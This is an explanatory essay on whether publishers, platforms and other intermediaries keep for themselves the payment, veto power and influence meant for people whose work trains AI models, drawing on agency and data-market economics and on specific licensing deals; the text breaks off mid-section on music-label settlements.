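# Whether intermediaries capture mechanisms meant to give individuals a say over AI

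## What it means for an intermediary to capture a say over AI

People whose writing, data or opinions go into artificial intelligence seldom deal directly with the companies that build it. An intermediary is a body that stands between individuals and an AI company and negotiates, licenses, collects or speaks for them. It may be a book publisher, an online platform, a union, the organiser of a public consultation, or a collecting society, which licenses many rightsholders' works together and divides the royalties. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, report about 280 content licensing deals between rightsholders and AI companies as of April 2026. When an intermediary is meant to bring individuals money or a voice, it is well placed to keep some of either for itself or let the AI company have it.

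A hypothetical but ordinary nonfiction writer published a book with HarperCollins some years ago and has posted on Reddit for a decade. She also joined an online consultation in which a nonprofit gathered views on how a chatbot should handle political questions and sent a summary to the chatbot's maker. Her book, posts and opinions have all reached AI companies without her ever speaking to one.

Somebody asked her permission to use her book. HarperCollins agreed in 2024 to let a technology company train models on selected older nonfiction titles. Publishers Weekly (2024) reported that the deal lasts three years, includes only authors who opt in, and pays $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but Bloomberg, relying on an anonymous source, identified it as Microsoft. Nobody asked her permission to use her posts, beyond the terms she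 accepted when she signed up. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' content, according to a Reuters report that 404 Media relayed in 2024. She received a thank-you message for her opinions.

She might want payment, the power to refuse, or some influence on how the models behave, and an arrangement may supply some of these without the others. The HarperCollins offer gives her money and a right to say no, but hardly any influence. It limits the model's output to 200 consecutive words or 5 percent of a book's text, which protects the book's sales but doesn't affect how a chatbot talks about politics. The consultation offers only a chance of influence. The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement provides money without any power to refuse, because it compensates authors for infringement that had already happened. It pays about $3,100 a title, according to *Authors have mixed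 feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026). A writer who would not license her book at any price gains nothing when her publisher negotiates a higher payment.

### How text and rules get into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers. In the first phase of training, a program has the model predict the next word in a text, over and over, and adjusts the numbers slightly whenever the prediction is off. The numbers end up holding patterns drawn from all the text, with no separate entry for a given book that an engineer could later remove. The power to refuse is therefore most useful before training starts. Saltman, writing for the maker of a tool that deletes posts, reports in *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop* that when a user deletes a post, Reddit notifies the companies that license its data, whose contracts oblige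 them to stop using and displaying it. A model that has already trained on the post keeps whatever it learned.

Text can also reach a model later, when a user asks a question and the system fetches a page to quote or summarise. Withdrawal works much better in this case because the system has to fetch the page again each time.

A licence is permission to copy particular works for a set period, purpose and price. Whoever holds the right to grant that permission can sell it, which is how a publisher or platform becomes an intermediary.

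Models mostly acquire rules of behaviour in a second phase. The company pays people to judge the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The company also writes down how the model should behave, trains it to comply, and can place extra instructions in front of every conversation. An opinion voiced in a consultation affects the model only if somebody at the company builds it into one of these steps. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find openings for public input at every stage, from the decision whether to build a system at all to the choice of data, labels and training objectives. They observe that a small number of people currently make many of the consequential choices. They also suggest that advocacy groups or regulators with enough technical expertise could represent a public that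 mostly lacks it, which would add another intermediary.

### Principals, agents and captured regulators

Economists call the writer a principal and the publisher her agent. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973), an agency relationship arises when one party "acts for, on behalf of, or as representative for the other" in some domain of decisions. The agent chooses an act *a*, which produces a payoff *w(a, θ)* that also depends on a random state of the world *θ*. The principal keeps the payoff minus a fee *f*, which varies with the size of the payoff. The agent picks the act that maximises the expected value of *G(f)*, where *G* measures the agent's satisfaction. This may differ from the act the principal wants, which maximises the expected value of *U(w − f)*, where *U* measures her satisfaction. If the principal could see what the agent did, she could order the act she wants, but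 monitoring costs money, and with many agents it may cost more than it is worth.

Ross shows that, for a limited class of attitudes to risk, a fee made up of a fixed sum plus a fixed share of the payoff leads the agent to choose exactly what the principal would have chosen. This is an argument for commissions, and it explains why a publisher on a percentage and its author both want a higher price. But the payoff includes only what the contract measures. A publisher that takes half of each licence fee earns nothing from authors who decline, so the commission gives it no reason to make declining easy.

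The publisher's and the author's interests can differ even on price. Suppose another round of bargaining would raise the fee from $5,000 to $6,000 a title but cost the publisher $600 a title. The publisher's half of the increase is only $500, so it stops bargaining, and the author loses the $500 she would have received. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, call this kind of loss the residual loss. They define agency costs as the sum of this loss, what the principal spends on monitoring (an audit of royalty statements, for example) and what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct. They stress that the problem is general, and their examples include unions and cooperatives, which belong to their members.

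Mitnick, who developed a theory of agency independently of Ross, writes in *Papers on the Theory of Agency* that agents never behave exactly as principals prefer "because it does not pay to make it perfect." Some shortfall is therefore normal, and capture has to mean something worse. An intermediary captures a mechanism set up for individuals when it uses that mechanism mainly to benefit itself, beyond fair payment for its service, or to benefit the AI company.

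The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation, where the usual reference is *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971). Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." One example is the American quota on imported oil. Refiners could have sought a cash subsidy, but they would have had to share it with every new refiner, whereas the quota went to existing firms. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the quota in a direct and informed vote, but voting on every such question is impractical, so voters rely on representatives with wide discretion. Each voter also has little reason to study the matter, while the industry has a great deal at stake. AI licensing has the same imbalance, since our writer stands to receive $2,500 from the HarperCollins deal, while HarperCollins stands to receive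 that sum for each of many titles.

In the 1950s, Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein described agencies bending to the industries they regulated. Stigler added an economic explanation in "The Theory of Economic Regulation", though the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His evidence was thin. In the 1930s, states where railways ran longer hauls allowed heavier trucks, which Stigler attributed to long-haul railways having less to fear from trucks and so opposing them less. Carrigan and Coglianese reply that long hauls may simply be more common in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. They also argue that Stigler assumed private and public interests conflict, when a rule can serve both. Similarly, when a publisher keeps half of a licence fee, its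 gain could reflect capture or a fair price for useful work.

In Stigler's case, a body with power over an industry ends up serving that industry. An intermediary can likewise end up serving the AI company, for instance if a consultation organiser softens its findings to win the company's next contract. But it can also serve itself at the expense of both the company and the individual. The definition above covers both cases, since the individual loses the same thing in each.

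### Four questions for any arrangement

An intermediary's mandate is the authority that individuals gave it, including what that authority covers and how they can withdraw it. HarperCollins sought a narrow mandate. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* explains that standard trade contracts cover publication as a book or in excerpts and reserve all other rights to the author, so the publisher wrote to each author for express permission. Reddit's mandate is much broader. Its user agreement, in the July 2026 version that Saltman quotes, gives Reddit a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence that it can pass on to others and that expressly includes training AI. An earlier version, in Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), treats anyone who keeps using the site after a change of terms as having agreed to the change. The nonprofit that ran the consultation has hardly any mandate,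 because participants told it what they thought but did not appoint it to speak for them.

An intermediary can have a valid mandate and still leave the individual out of every later decision. HarperCollins chose the buyer and settled the price and the restrictions on output; the author could accept the package or, as the publisher's statement in Fortune (2024) put it, pass. Participants in a consultation usually make none of the decisions that matter: which questions to ask, which answers go into the summary, and what the company does with it.

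What share passes through? The pass-through share is the money that reaches individuals divided by the money the AI company pays. For one HarperCollins title:

AI company pays $5,000; author receives $2,500.  
Pass-through share = $2,500 ÷ $5,000 = 50%.

Each further intermediary lowers the author's share. If her literary agent takes 15 percent of her half, she is left with $2,125, or 42.5 percent of the total. She receives cash because HarperCollins pays the author's half outright. If it had instead set the money against her advance, the sum a publisher pays before a book has earned anything, she would have received no cash unless the book had already earned back that advance.

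Reddit's users receive none of the licensing money, according to Saltman. Reddit's "other revenue", which Saltman describes as almost entirely licensing, came to $48 million out of $895 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*. Divided among the site's 130 million daily users, all of it would come to about 37 cents each for the quarter. The power to refuse to have her posts licensed is probably worth more to a user than the money.

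Can the individual leave? Our writer can delete her posts, with the limits described above. If she only closes her account, the 2024 agreement's section on her content still applies. Jurcys and Fenwick use Taylor Swift to show how hard leaving can be. Early on, Swift signed away the recordings of six albums, as new musicians commonly do, and she could not buy them back on acceptable terms when the label changed hands. She still held the rights to the songs themselves, so she re-recorded them, and her fans switched to the new versions. Few artists could have done that, and record labels have since extended the period during which their contracts forbid re-recording.

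### Why taking a cut is not capture

A low pass-through share is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove capture, because intermediaries do things that individuals cannot. Most obviously, they save on transaction costs, the expense of finding the other party, agreeing terms and enforcing them. If a million writers each had to negotiate with twenty AI companies, there would be twenty million negotiations. A single intermediary would need about a million sign-ups and twenty contracts. Jurcys and Fenwick, who are critical of the big rightsholders, accept that dealing with creators one at a time would be prohibitively expensive. They also note that a lone blogger, unlike a large news company, cannot tell an AI firm to pay or face a lawsuit.

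A threat to sue has to be credible, and lawsuits cost money. By September 2026, publishers had brought roughly ten coordinated suits against AI companies, and authors had driven at least fifteen others, according to Publishers Weekly figures in Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026). The Authors Guild, also an intermediary, is a plaintiff in the authors' litigation. Publishers also prepare the files and supply the descriptive data that make a book usable for training.

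The Guild argues that the author should get most of the licensing money, with the publisher keeping the equivalent of an agent's fee plus whatever covers its extra labour or rights. By that standard, it finds that an even split "gives far too much to the publisher", though it gives HarperCollins some credit for the time and resources it put into building an ethical way to license. The Guild represents authors and can be expected to argue for a larger author's share, but its standard can be used to check the split. If an agent's fee is 15 percent of the full $5,000, then $750 of the publisher's $2,500 is commission. The other $1,750 has to pay for files, data and negotiation, which comes to $1.75 million over a thousand titles. HarperCollins's accounts could show whether it spent anything close to that.

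The test for capture compares what people got through the intermediary with what they would have obtained without it. A single backlist author approaching an AI company on her own would most likely have obtained nothing, and almost any intermediary would pass a comparison with nothing. It is fairer to compare the deal with the best arrangement she could realistically have had, which may involve a different intermediary. If nobody else would have sold the licence, HarperCollins left her $2,500 better off. If an agent could have sold it on the same terms for a 15 percent commission, she would have kept $4,250, so going through the publisher cost her $1,750.

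## Why individuals need an intermediary, and why it can keep the gains

An author with one old book has little bargaining power, partly because a contract for a single title is not worth an AI company's time. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) puts individual creators below the minimum deal size that AI labs will consider. But her position would be weak even if contracts cost nothing to write, because other people's writing can largely substitute for hers. This is a data externality, in which one person's data reveals something about others and so lowers the price each can ask.

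### A thousand similar people

Suppose a company wants to learn something that similar people have in common, and that data from *n* of them is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) million dollars to it. One person's data is worth $500,000, two people's about $667,000 and a thousand people's $999,001. Each new person adds less than the one before, because the company already knows most of what she could reveal. The thousandth person adds

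1,000/1,001 − 999/1,000 = 1/1,001,000 of a million dollars, or about $1.

Since the thousand people are alike, any of them can be treated as the last. If the company negotiates with each one separately, each can threaten to withhold only about $1 of value. Paying everyone that amount costs the company $999, or 0.1 percent of what the data is worth to it. If all thousand refuse together, the company gets nothing, so they could ask for anything up to $999,001. An even split between the company and the group would give each person about $500.

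The bloc has to be nearly complete, however:

| People in the bloc | Company's loss if the bloc refuses | Loss per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1.00 |
| 500 | $997 | $1.99 |
| 900 | $8,902 | $9.89 |
| 990 | $89,910 | $90.82 |
| 1,000 | $999,001 | $999.00 |

A union of 500 people in a group of 1,000 has hardly more leverage per member than one person acting alone, because the other 500 already supply almost everything the company wants.

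The same arithmetic applies between the bloc and its members. Suppose an intermediary signs up all thousand people and sells their data for close to $999,001. A member who threatens to leave would take away only about $1 of value, so an intermediary free to set its own terms could pay each member $1 and keep the rest. The data externality that makes people need an intermediary also lets it keep most of what it wins. Actual deals are at least consistent with this, since only 7 of the 24 major ones listed in *The Economics of AI Training Data* pay the original creators.

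The example simplifies the published models, in which people's data can differ and payment can depend on both the data's value and the harm it does. But the formula has a basis in statistics. If *n* people each give a noisy reading of a trait they share, and the noise has the same variance as the trait, their readings together explain a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the trait's variance (assuming normal distributions).

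### An intermediary that works for itself

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2021), in *The Economics of Social Data*, model a market with many consumers, one data intermediary and one producer. The intermediary resembles a large platform or a data broker. It buys from consumers and has no duty to represent them. Each consumer has only a rough idea of how much she values the producer's product, and this rough idea is the data she can sell. The model then runs in four steps:

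1. The intermediary offers each consumer a fee for her data. Consumers accept or refuse before they know what the data will show, much as users accept a platform's terms before they post anything.
2. The intermediary offers the collected data to the producer, also for a fee.
3. The producer and the consumers receive the data. Consumers learn more about their own tastes, and the producer learns what they are willing to pay.
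4. The producer sets its prices, and consumers decide how much to buy.

Let *G* be the fraction of the variation in a consumer's willingness to pay that the data explains. The producer gains *G*/4 per consumer because it can charge more when demand is high, but the intermediary takes all of this gain through its fee. Pricing based on the data costs each consumer 3*G*/8, although she may recover some of that by learning about her own tastes.

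One might expect the intermediary to have to compensate her for the full 3*G*/8. But if she refuses, the producer can still predict her demand from everyone else's data, so she suffers most of the harm anyway. The intermediary only has to cover the extra harm that her own data causes:

fee = 3/8 × (*G* with her data − *G* without it).

The formula from the worked example applies when all consumers have the same tastes. With that formula in these equations, two consumers together receive 37.5 percent of what the producer pays, ten receive 1.5 percent, and a thousand receive 0.00015 percent.

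The general result is similar. As the number of consumers grows, the payment to each falls towards zero, and total payments stay below a fixed ceiling and can even fall. The intermediary's profit grows in proportion to the number of consumers, and in the limit its profit per consumer is the same as if the data had been free. Bergemann and colleagues also consider a case less favourable to the intermediary, in which it approaches consumers one by one and has to compensate the first for her entire loss. Total payments then keep rising, but no faster than the logarithm of the number of consumers, so the intermediary still keeps nearly all the gains.

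The result depends on the intermediary removing names from the data, which it prefers to do. If it kept the names, the producer could charge each consumer according to her individual taste. Nobody else's data could reveal that taste, so her fee would stay above zero however many people joined. The externality can also be positive. If people's needs are unrelated but they all misjudge them in the same way, each person's data helps the others correct the error. Sharing can then benefit everyone, but the intermediary cannot profit from it.

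Bergemann and colleagues conclude that giving people control rights over their data is not enough, because a person in a large market will sell those rights for almost nothing. One remedy they mention is a consumer union that bargains for everyone at once.

### Why a second intermediary may not help

The intermediary in that model is a monopolist, but Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* shows why a rival may not bid up the price of data. Suppose a consumer's data is worth $10 to a retailer, whose use of it would cost her $2. A monopoly intermediary pays her $2, sells the data for $10 and keeps $8. If only one intermediary could buy the data, as only one dealer can buy a used car, a rival would offer $3, the first would counter with $4, and the bidding would continue to $10.

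But she can sell the same data twice. If one intermediary offers $2 and another offers $3, she accepts both. The retailer can then get identical data from either intermediary, so they undercut each other until the price reaches zero, and the second intermediary loses its $3. Because the second intermediary foresees this, it makes no serious offer, and she receives $2, as she did under monopoly.

Competition does help the consumer when the retailer's use of her data benefits her. A monopolist would charge her for that benefit, but a rival would undercut the charge until it disappeared. Ichihashi also considers intermediaries that choose their offers at random. The consumer then does better but still gets at most half of the total gain.

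Exclusive contracts would restore the bidding. If each intermediary pays her only if she sells to nobody else, offers rise to $10, although the intermediaries need a way to check that she complies. She could also have an organization bargain for her. Ichihashi considers a suggestion that mobile phone carriers negotiate with platforms over their subscribers' data. A carrier able to make a final offer would obtain the full $10, and competition between carriers would force them to pass it on if each consumer used only one carrier. Both remedies require her to commit to a single buyer or representative, which strengthens her position against buyers but makes an unsatisfactory intermediary harder to leave.

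### When the buyer sets the price

In both of these models the data already exists. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) studies how payment affects the effort creators put into producing it. In its model, an AI firm wants to give the best possible answer to a user's query, and each creator's work approximates that answer with some error. Part of the error is the creator's own, and she can reduce it by working harder. The rest comes from a trend or bias that creators share to different degrees. Creators are original if the trend barely affects them and imitators if they follow it closely. The firm offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and she decides how much to supply. The firm's revenue rises with the precision of the answer it builds from everyone's work.

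In an illustrative example, each unit of an original creator's effort adds $100 to the firm's revenue, and supplying *h* units costs her $50*h*². Their combined gain is largest at one unit, which is worth $100 and costs her $50. If the firm pays *p* dollars per unit, she supplies *p*/100 units, so the firm could get a full unit only by paying $100 and keeping nothing. Its profit, (100 − *p*) × *p*/100, is highest at a price of $50, where she supplies half a unit. She then earns $25 for work that costs her $12.50, and the firm makes $25. Their combined gain is $37.50, compared with $50 if she supplied the full unit.

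This is ordinary buyer power, in which a large buyer keeps the price down by buying less. Dai and colleagues find, more surprisingly, that it discourages original creators most. An original creator supplies about half the effort that would be best for society, compared with about 79 percent in a very large market made up entirely of similar imitators. Imitators' work overlaps, so the ideal amount of effort from each is already low, and the firm gains little by reducing it further.

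Dai and colleagues call this gap the "originality penalty". It measures what original creators lose relative to the effort that the best outcome would call for. The name could mislead, because the firm does not pay these creators a lower price per unit. Overlap between creators affects only who bears the loss. It does not cause the overall shortfall, because the firm already allows for overlap when it sets prices.

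Dai and colleagues extend the model over time and find what they call a "curse of precision". As AI tools improve, imitators rely on them more and their work becomes more alike, which lowers the price the firm will pay. If original creators then leave, the AI model's precision cannot rise above a certain limit, however much imitative work is added. They assume here that the firm pays everyone the same price because it cannot tell original work from imitation. They acknowledge that a firm able to price the two separately could keep its original creators.

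### An intermediary that keeps nothing

Their remedy is an intermediary that holds the rights of a critical mass of creators and bargains for them as one. It uses a two-part tariff, which combines a price per unit with a fixed sum. Creator *i*, who supplies effort *hᵢ*, receives

*Pᵢ* = *c* × *hᵢ*\* × *hᵢ* + *Bᵢ*,

where *hᵢ*\* is the socially best effort, *c* sets how quickly her costs rise and *Bᵢ* is the fixed sum. The AI firm pays the same amounts per unit plus a fixed sum of its own, and either fixed sum can be negative.

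In the example above, *c* is 100 and the best effort is one unit, so the price per unit rises to $100 and the creator supplies the full unit. This price alone would leave the firm with no profit, and it would refuse the deal, so the fixed sums return some of the money to it. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, neither has an alternative, and the intermediary costs nothing to run, they split the $50 gain equally and $25 returns to the firm. The creator receives a net $75, of which $50 covers her work, so she gains $25, twice what she made alone. The firm's profit is the same $25 as before.

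When creators differ, the intermediary also has to divide the money among them. Dai and colleagues use weights inspired by the Aumann–Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain. The calculation raises everyone's effort together from zero to the best level and credits each creator with what her effort adds along the way. For the thousand similar people, this would give each an equal share, about $999, because it counts the early stages, when data was scarce and valuable. Paying only for the final contribution would give each of them $1. A creator whose work overlaps little with anyone else's adds value throughout, so she gets a larger share.

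All this relies on an intermediary with no interests of its own. Dai and colleagues assume that it knows every creator's originality, costs and alternatives, and that it pays out everything beyond its running costs. They say that they set aside "principal-agent problems between the intermediary and human creators", and that the design "should not be viewed as a definitive policy solution". They defend the design as a benchmark because the failures it corrects would exist even with perfect information. That seems reasonable, but the model can show only that collective bargaining creates a gain, because it assumes that creators receive their share.

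If the example had no break-even rule and the AI firm bought only through the intermediary, the creator would accept any net payment above the $50 her work costs her. The intermediary could keep almost $25 of the $75, and the pass-through share would fall from 100 percent to about 67 percent. She would do twice as much work as before and gain almost nothing. Imperfect information would make this harder to detect, because a creator who cannot check how the intermediary judged her originality cannot tell whether her weight is fair.

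### Unions, brokers and the final offer

*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) compares a creators' union with a profit-seeking broker. In its model, a platform needs certain amounts of content in several fields. It buys some from human creators and produces more with generative AI trained on their work. The platform does not know the creators' costs, so it asks them to report these and sets payments that make it worthwhile to report honestly. When a union reports for all the creators at once, the platform has less power over price and its revenue falls. If the platform aims to minimise total production costs rather than its own spending, the union changes who gets the money but not what anyone produces.

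The broker does worse than the union because it signs a public contract to deliver fixed quantities before it knows the creators' costs. It then has to deliver, so it pays every creator as if her costs were the highest possible. Creators with low costs gain from this and the broker makes no profit, so the worse result does not come from exploiting creators. Platform revenue and total welfare are both lower than when a welfare-maximising platform deals directly with creators or their union.

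This is almost the reverse of what Bergemann and colleagues found, in large part because the two models differ in who makes the final offer. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the intermediary makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to consumers and to the producer, so it can push both down to the least they will accept. In the model by Ai and colleagues, the platform makes such an offer to the broker. An intermediary's ability to keep the gains therefore depends on its bargaining position with both sides, and a broker facing a dominant AI company may keep little. Simulations by Ai and colleagues gave the same ranking as their theorems, but the simulations used randomly drawn costs, so they check the mathematics and offer no evidence about real data markets.

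### From shopping data to books

These models are theoretical, and several were built for consumer data, so their assumptions may not all hold for books and articles. The assumption that people's data overlaps probably holds for AI training. Jurcys and Fenwick call it well established that the marginal value of a single work in a huge training corpus is often close to zero, though they don't measure it. Training also resembles the case where the intermediary removes names, since a model learns general patterns that seldom depend on who wrote what. The overlap assumption is weaker when a system fetches a particular page to answer a question. If a newspaper has the only report of an event, no other data can replace it, so the report's price need not fall towards zero.

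The bloc has leverage only if its refusal affects the company, and for published books that depends partly on the law. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, meaning lawful without permission, but its use of pirated copies was not. If a company can lawfully train on any book it buys, a boycott by every author would do it very little harm. The authors could not then obtain the $999,001 in the worked example, however well organised they were.

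Consumers in Bergemann and colleagues' model lose through higher prices, whereas a writer may lose sales to a chatbot. Refusing to share data does little to protect either of them. In the writer's case, a chatbot trained on everyone else's books still competes with hers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that payment can even increase this competition. In its model, a platform sells the work of two creators alongside AI content trained on that work. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to keep the price of human work low enough that even the lower-quality creator makes some sales, or she will leave with her data. Once the platform has to share its AI revenue, she stays for that income alone. The platform then raises the price of human work, and she sells nothing.

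Both creators in this model end up with more money, so a creator who only wants payment should welcome the result, but one who wants readers may not. But the model has only two creators, which makes each hard to replace. A platform with thousands would lose little if one left and would have little reason to protect her sales.

Ichihashi's result may apply less to authors than to shoppers. A shopper can give the same location data to many apps, whereas an author can grant one publisher or agent the exclusive right to license her book. Intermediaries then have a reason to compete for her, at least until she signs. Several AI companies also buy text, and an author can license the same book to more than one of them, so Dai and colleagues' assumption of a single powerful buyer is too strong.

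Dai and colleagues' argument about effort has little bearing on books that already exist. The HarperCollins offer covered older titles, and no payment now can make those books better, so the split only determines who gets the money. For new work, the two-part tariff requires somebody to measure quality. Dai and colleagues point to automated tests for code, scoring rubrics and verified credentials, which suit people hired to produce or judge training examples. No comparable test exists for a novel, so an intermediary that paid novelists for originality would have to rely on its own judgement.

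## Licences that publishers and platforms sell for other people's work

A publisher or platform usually acquires the right to license a work years before any AI company makes an offer. In a typical sale, the intermediary agrees on a price and some limits on use, hands over the files or opens a data feed, and collects the money. The share it owes a creator depends mostly on a contract she accepted when hardly anybody was thinking about AI.

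### Where the right to sell comes from

Reddit's user agreement lets the site license our writer's posts without asking her again. She still owns the copyright and could in principle also sell the posts herself, but a company that already buys the whole feed has no reason to pay her.

American copyright law treats the employer as the author of work that employees produce as part of their jobs, so a newspaper owns its staff reporters' articles from the start. Freelancers keep their copyright unless they sign it away.

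Trade authors usually keep the AI rights to their books, as HarperCollins's authors did. But academic authors commonly have to transfer their copyright to the publisher, or grant it an exclusive licence, as a condition of publication, in terms often broad enough to cover AI training.

In music, the record label usually owns the recording. The featured artist earns royalties under a contract, and the songwriters have separate rights in the song. Session musicians play for a fee, and their claims on later uses come from a union agreement. A single licence can therefore pass on a different share of the money to each group.

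These arrangements also determine who would benefit from a law requiring consent. Jurcys and Fenwick describe a bipartisan US Senate bill that would make AI companies liable for training on a work without the rights holder's express permission. Our writer would gain a veto over her book, but a reporter or a session musician would gain nothing directly, because the newspaper or the label holds the rights.

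### What the count of 24 deals measures

*The Economics of AI Training Data*, by Hamidah Oderinwale and Anna Kazlauskas, finds that only 7 of 24 major deals pay the original creators. It relies on public announcements, company filings and media reports, which it calls incomplete but representative. It gives no rule for which deals count as major, and one of its charts covers 78 deals. The list of 24 stops in 2025 and is less than a tenth of the about 280 deals that Jurcys and Fenwick report.

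Their table supports a weaker conclusion than the headline number. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark only nine deals as paying creators nothing. To reach 17 non-paying deals, the count has to include eight others:

- three in which they call payment unclear
- Shutterstock's image licences, which pay contributors in part
- the sale of 49 percent of Scale AI, a data-labelling company
- the takeover of Informatica, a data-software company
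- a set of free public datasets
- apparently the Anthropic settlement, which does pay authors.

The count makes more sense without the two corporate deals, the free datasets, the settlement and Mercor, a firm that hires experts to produce new material. That leaves 19 licences for existing material, of which six pay creators, nine do not, and four are unclear or partial. Of the 15 with a clear answer, 40 percent pay creators, compared with 29 percent in the original count. At least one entry also looks wrong, because it lists Universal and Warner as licensing music to startups including Suno in 2024, the year both labels sued Suno.

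Counting deals gives a small licence the same weight as a large one. SourceAudio's multi-year music licence, which pays artists, is worth about $10 million. News Corp's licence to OpenAI, which pays its journalists nothing extra, is worth more than $250 million over five years. Measured in money, the creators' share is probably well below either percentage. But a "No" in the table can cover both a reporter who earned a salary for the articles and a Reddit user who earned nothing.

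Oderinwale and Kazlauskas both work for Open Data Labs, which stands to gain if people believe that existing intermediaries leave creators out. Kazlauskas is its co-founder and chief executive, according to CoinDesk's conference profile *Anna Kazlauskas*, and the company created Vana, a network for data that users own. MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* explains that users who contribute data to a model there receive a proportional stake in it. Vana's media kit describes Open Data Labs as the team that turns the network into data services for organisations building AI. This commercial interest does not invalidate the count, because anyone can check it row by row, but every doubtful case was counted in the company's favour.

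### Four kinds of licence

The count says little about why some creators get paid and others do not. The terms of individual deals are more informative:

| Licence | Source of the right to sell | Were creators asked? | Reported price | Pass-through share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit to Google | User agreement | No | About $60 million a year | 0% |
| Wiley to Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity | Author contracts | Contracts seldom require it | $23 million | Unknown |
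| Taylor & Francis to Microsoft | Author contracts | Contracts seldom require it | About $10 million | Unknown |
| HarperCollins, reportedly to Microsoft | New permission from each author | Yes | $5,000 a title | 50% before agents' fees |
| Universal and Warner to Udio, and Warner to Suno | Ownership of recordings | Featured artists, for some uses | Undisclosed | Unknown overall; 0% so far for session musicians, according to their union |

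### Reddit's extra income

Google pays Reddit for a continuing feed of posts for both search and training. Reddit's users receive none of this money, but they can use the site for free. *The Economics of AI Training Data* describes this as an implicit exchange, in which people give up rights over their data in return for a free service.

This defence would be stronger if the licence had funded the service when people were writing the posts. Advertising was already Reddit's main source of income, and it still is. Rijo reports that Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. Google's fee comes to about $15 million a quarter. The licence added income from posts that people had already written, without changing what they received in return. However, Reddit lost money for most of its history, so investors had long subsidised the free service and could expect some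 return.

An equal split would give each user only cents, but Reddit could pay only those who contribute most. If it split half of Google's fee among its 100,000 most useful contributors, each would receive $300 a year. The cost of making small payments therefore does not explain why Reddit gives users none of the fee.

Users also have no part in deciding whether Reddit's licence with Google continues. In July 2026 Reddit was debating whether to renew it, because Google's AI answers were taking visitors away from the site, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026). Investors want more licensing, and Reddit's shares fell 21 percent, their worst drop ever, when the company announced no new data deals with its second-quarter results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). A user who objects to AI training might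 benefit if the Google deal lapsed, but it would lapse only because it no longer suited Reddit.

User protests have achieved little. In June 2023 thousands of Reddit communities closed temporarily over new charges for access to the site's data. Most of the protesters wanted to save third-party apps. Reddit kept the charges, which it had defended partly as a way to stop AI companies taking its data for free. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a partnership with OpenAI. Some contributors deleted or overwrote their answers in protest, but the site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Even if the deletions had lasted, the partnership would have lost little because of the data externality.

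### Academic publishers and HarperCollins

Academics who learned of the Taylor & Francis deal from news reports in 2024 objected that nobody had told them about it or offered them an opt-out. The publisher replied that the agreement limited verbatim copying and that authors would receive royalties under their contracts. *The Economics of AI Training Data* lists payment to creators as "unclear" for Taylor & Francis and "no" for Wiley. But Wiley also said in 2024 that it would pay authors according to their contracts, so "no" may be too harsh.

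Readers cannot work out either publisher's pass-through share from these statements. Suppose a $10 million licence covers 100,000 works and the publisher values each equally, at $100. An author whose contract gives her 10 percent of licensing income receives $10, and one entitled to half receives $50. Journal authors usually have no right to royalties and receive nothing. In this example, the overall share could be anything from zero to 50 percent, depending on the contracts and the mix of books and articles. The publisher also chooses how to value each work. Dividing the fee by length or by past sales would benefit different authors, and an author who saw only her own royalty statement could not tell whether the method was fair.

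Many academics care more about readers and citations than about small royalties, since a university usually pays their salary. AI training brings them few of either, because a trained model seldom shows which article a fact came from. Publishers do secure licence terms that a researcher could not arrange alone. Wiley's licence, for example, runs for a limited term and restricts use to a controlled environment. Publishers also organise peer review. These services justify some share of the fee, but they do not explain why the authors had no say in the sale.

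HarperCollins's share is set per title and stays at 50 percent however many authors accept, because those who decline bring in no money. The publisher needed each author's consent, so it had to make an offer that some of them would want. An academic publisher with a broad transfer of rights did not need to make such an offer. Trade authors also have agents and the Authors Guild to support them, so the wording of the contract may not explain the whole difference, but it did give HarperCollins's authors something to bargain with before the sale.

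Contributors can earn little even from a large share of the licence fee. Freepik, a stock-image company, licensed about 200 million images for roughly $6 million, or two to four cents each. A photographer with 1,000 pictures in that collection would receive at most $40, even if Freepik passed on the full fee.

### Record labels and the musicians they did not pay

In June 2024, Universal and Warner sued Suno and Udio, whose systems generate songs from written prompts. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that Suno told a court it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" available online. Universal reached a settlement and licensing deal with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno was training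 on licensed music under the Warner deal by September 2026. Universal had not settled with Suno by then, and Sony had not settled with either company.

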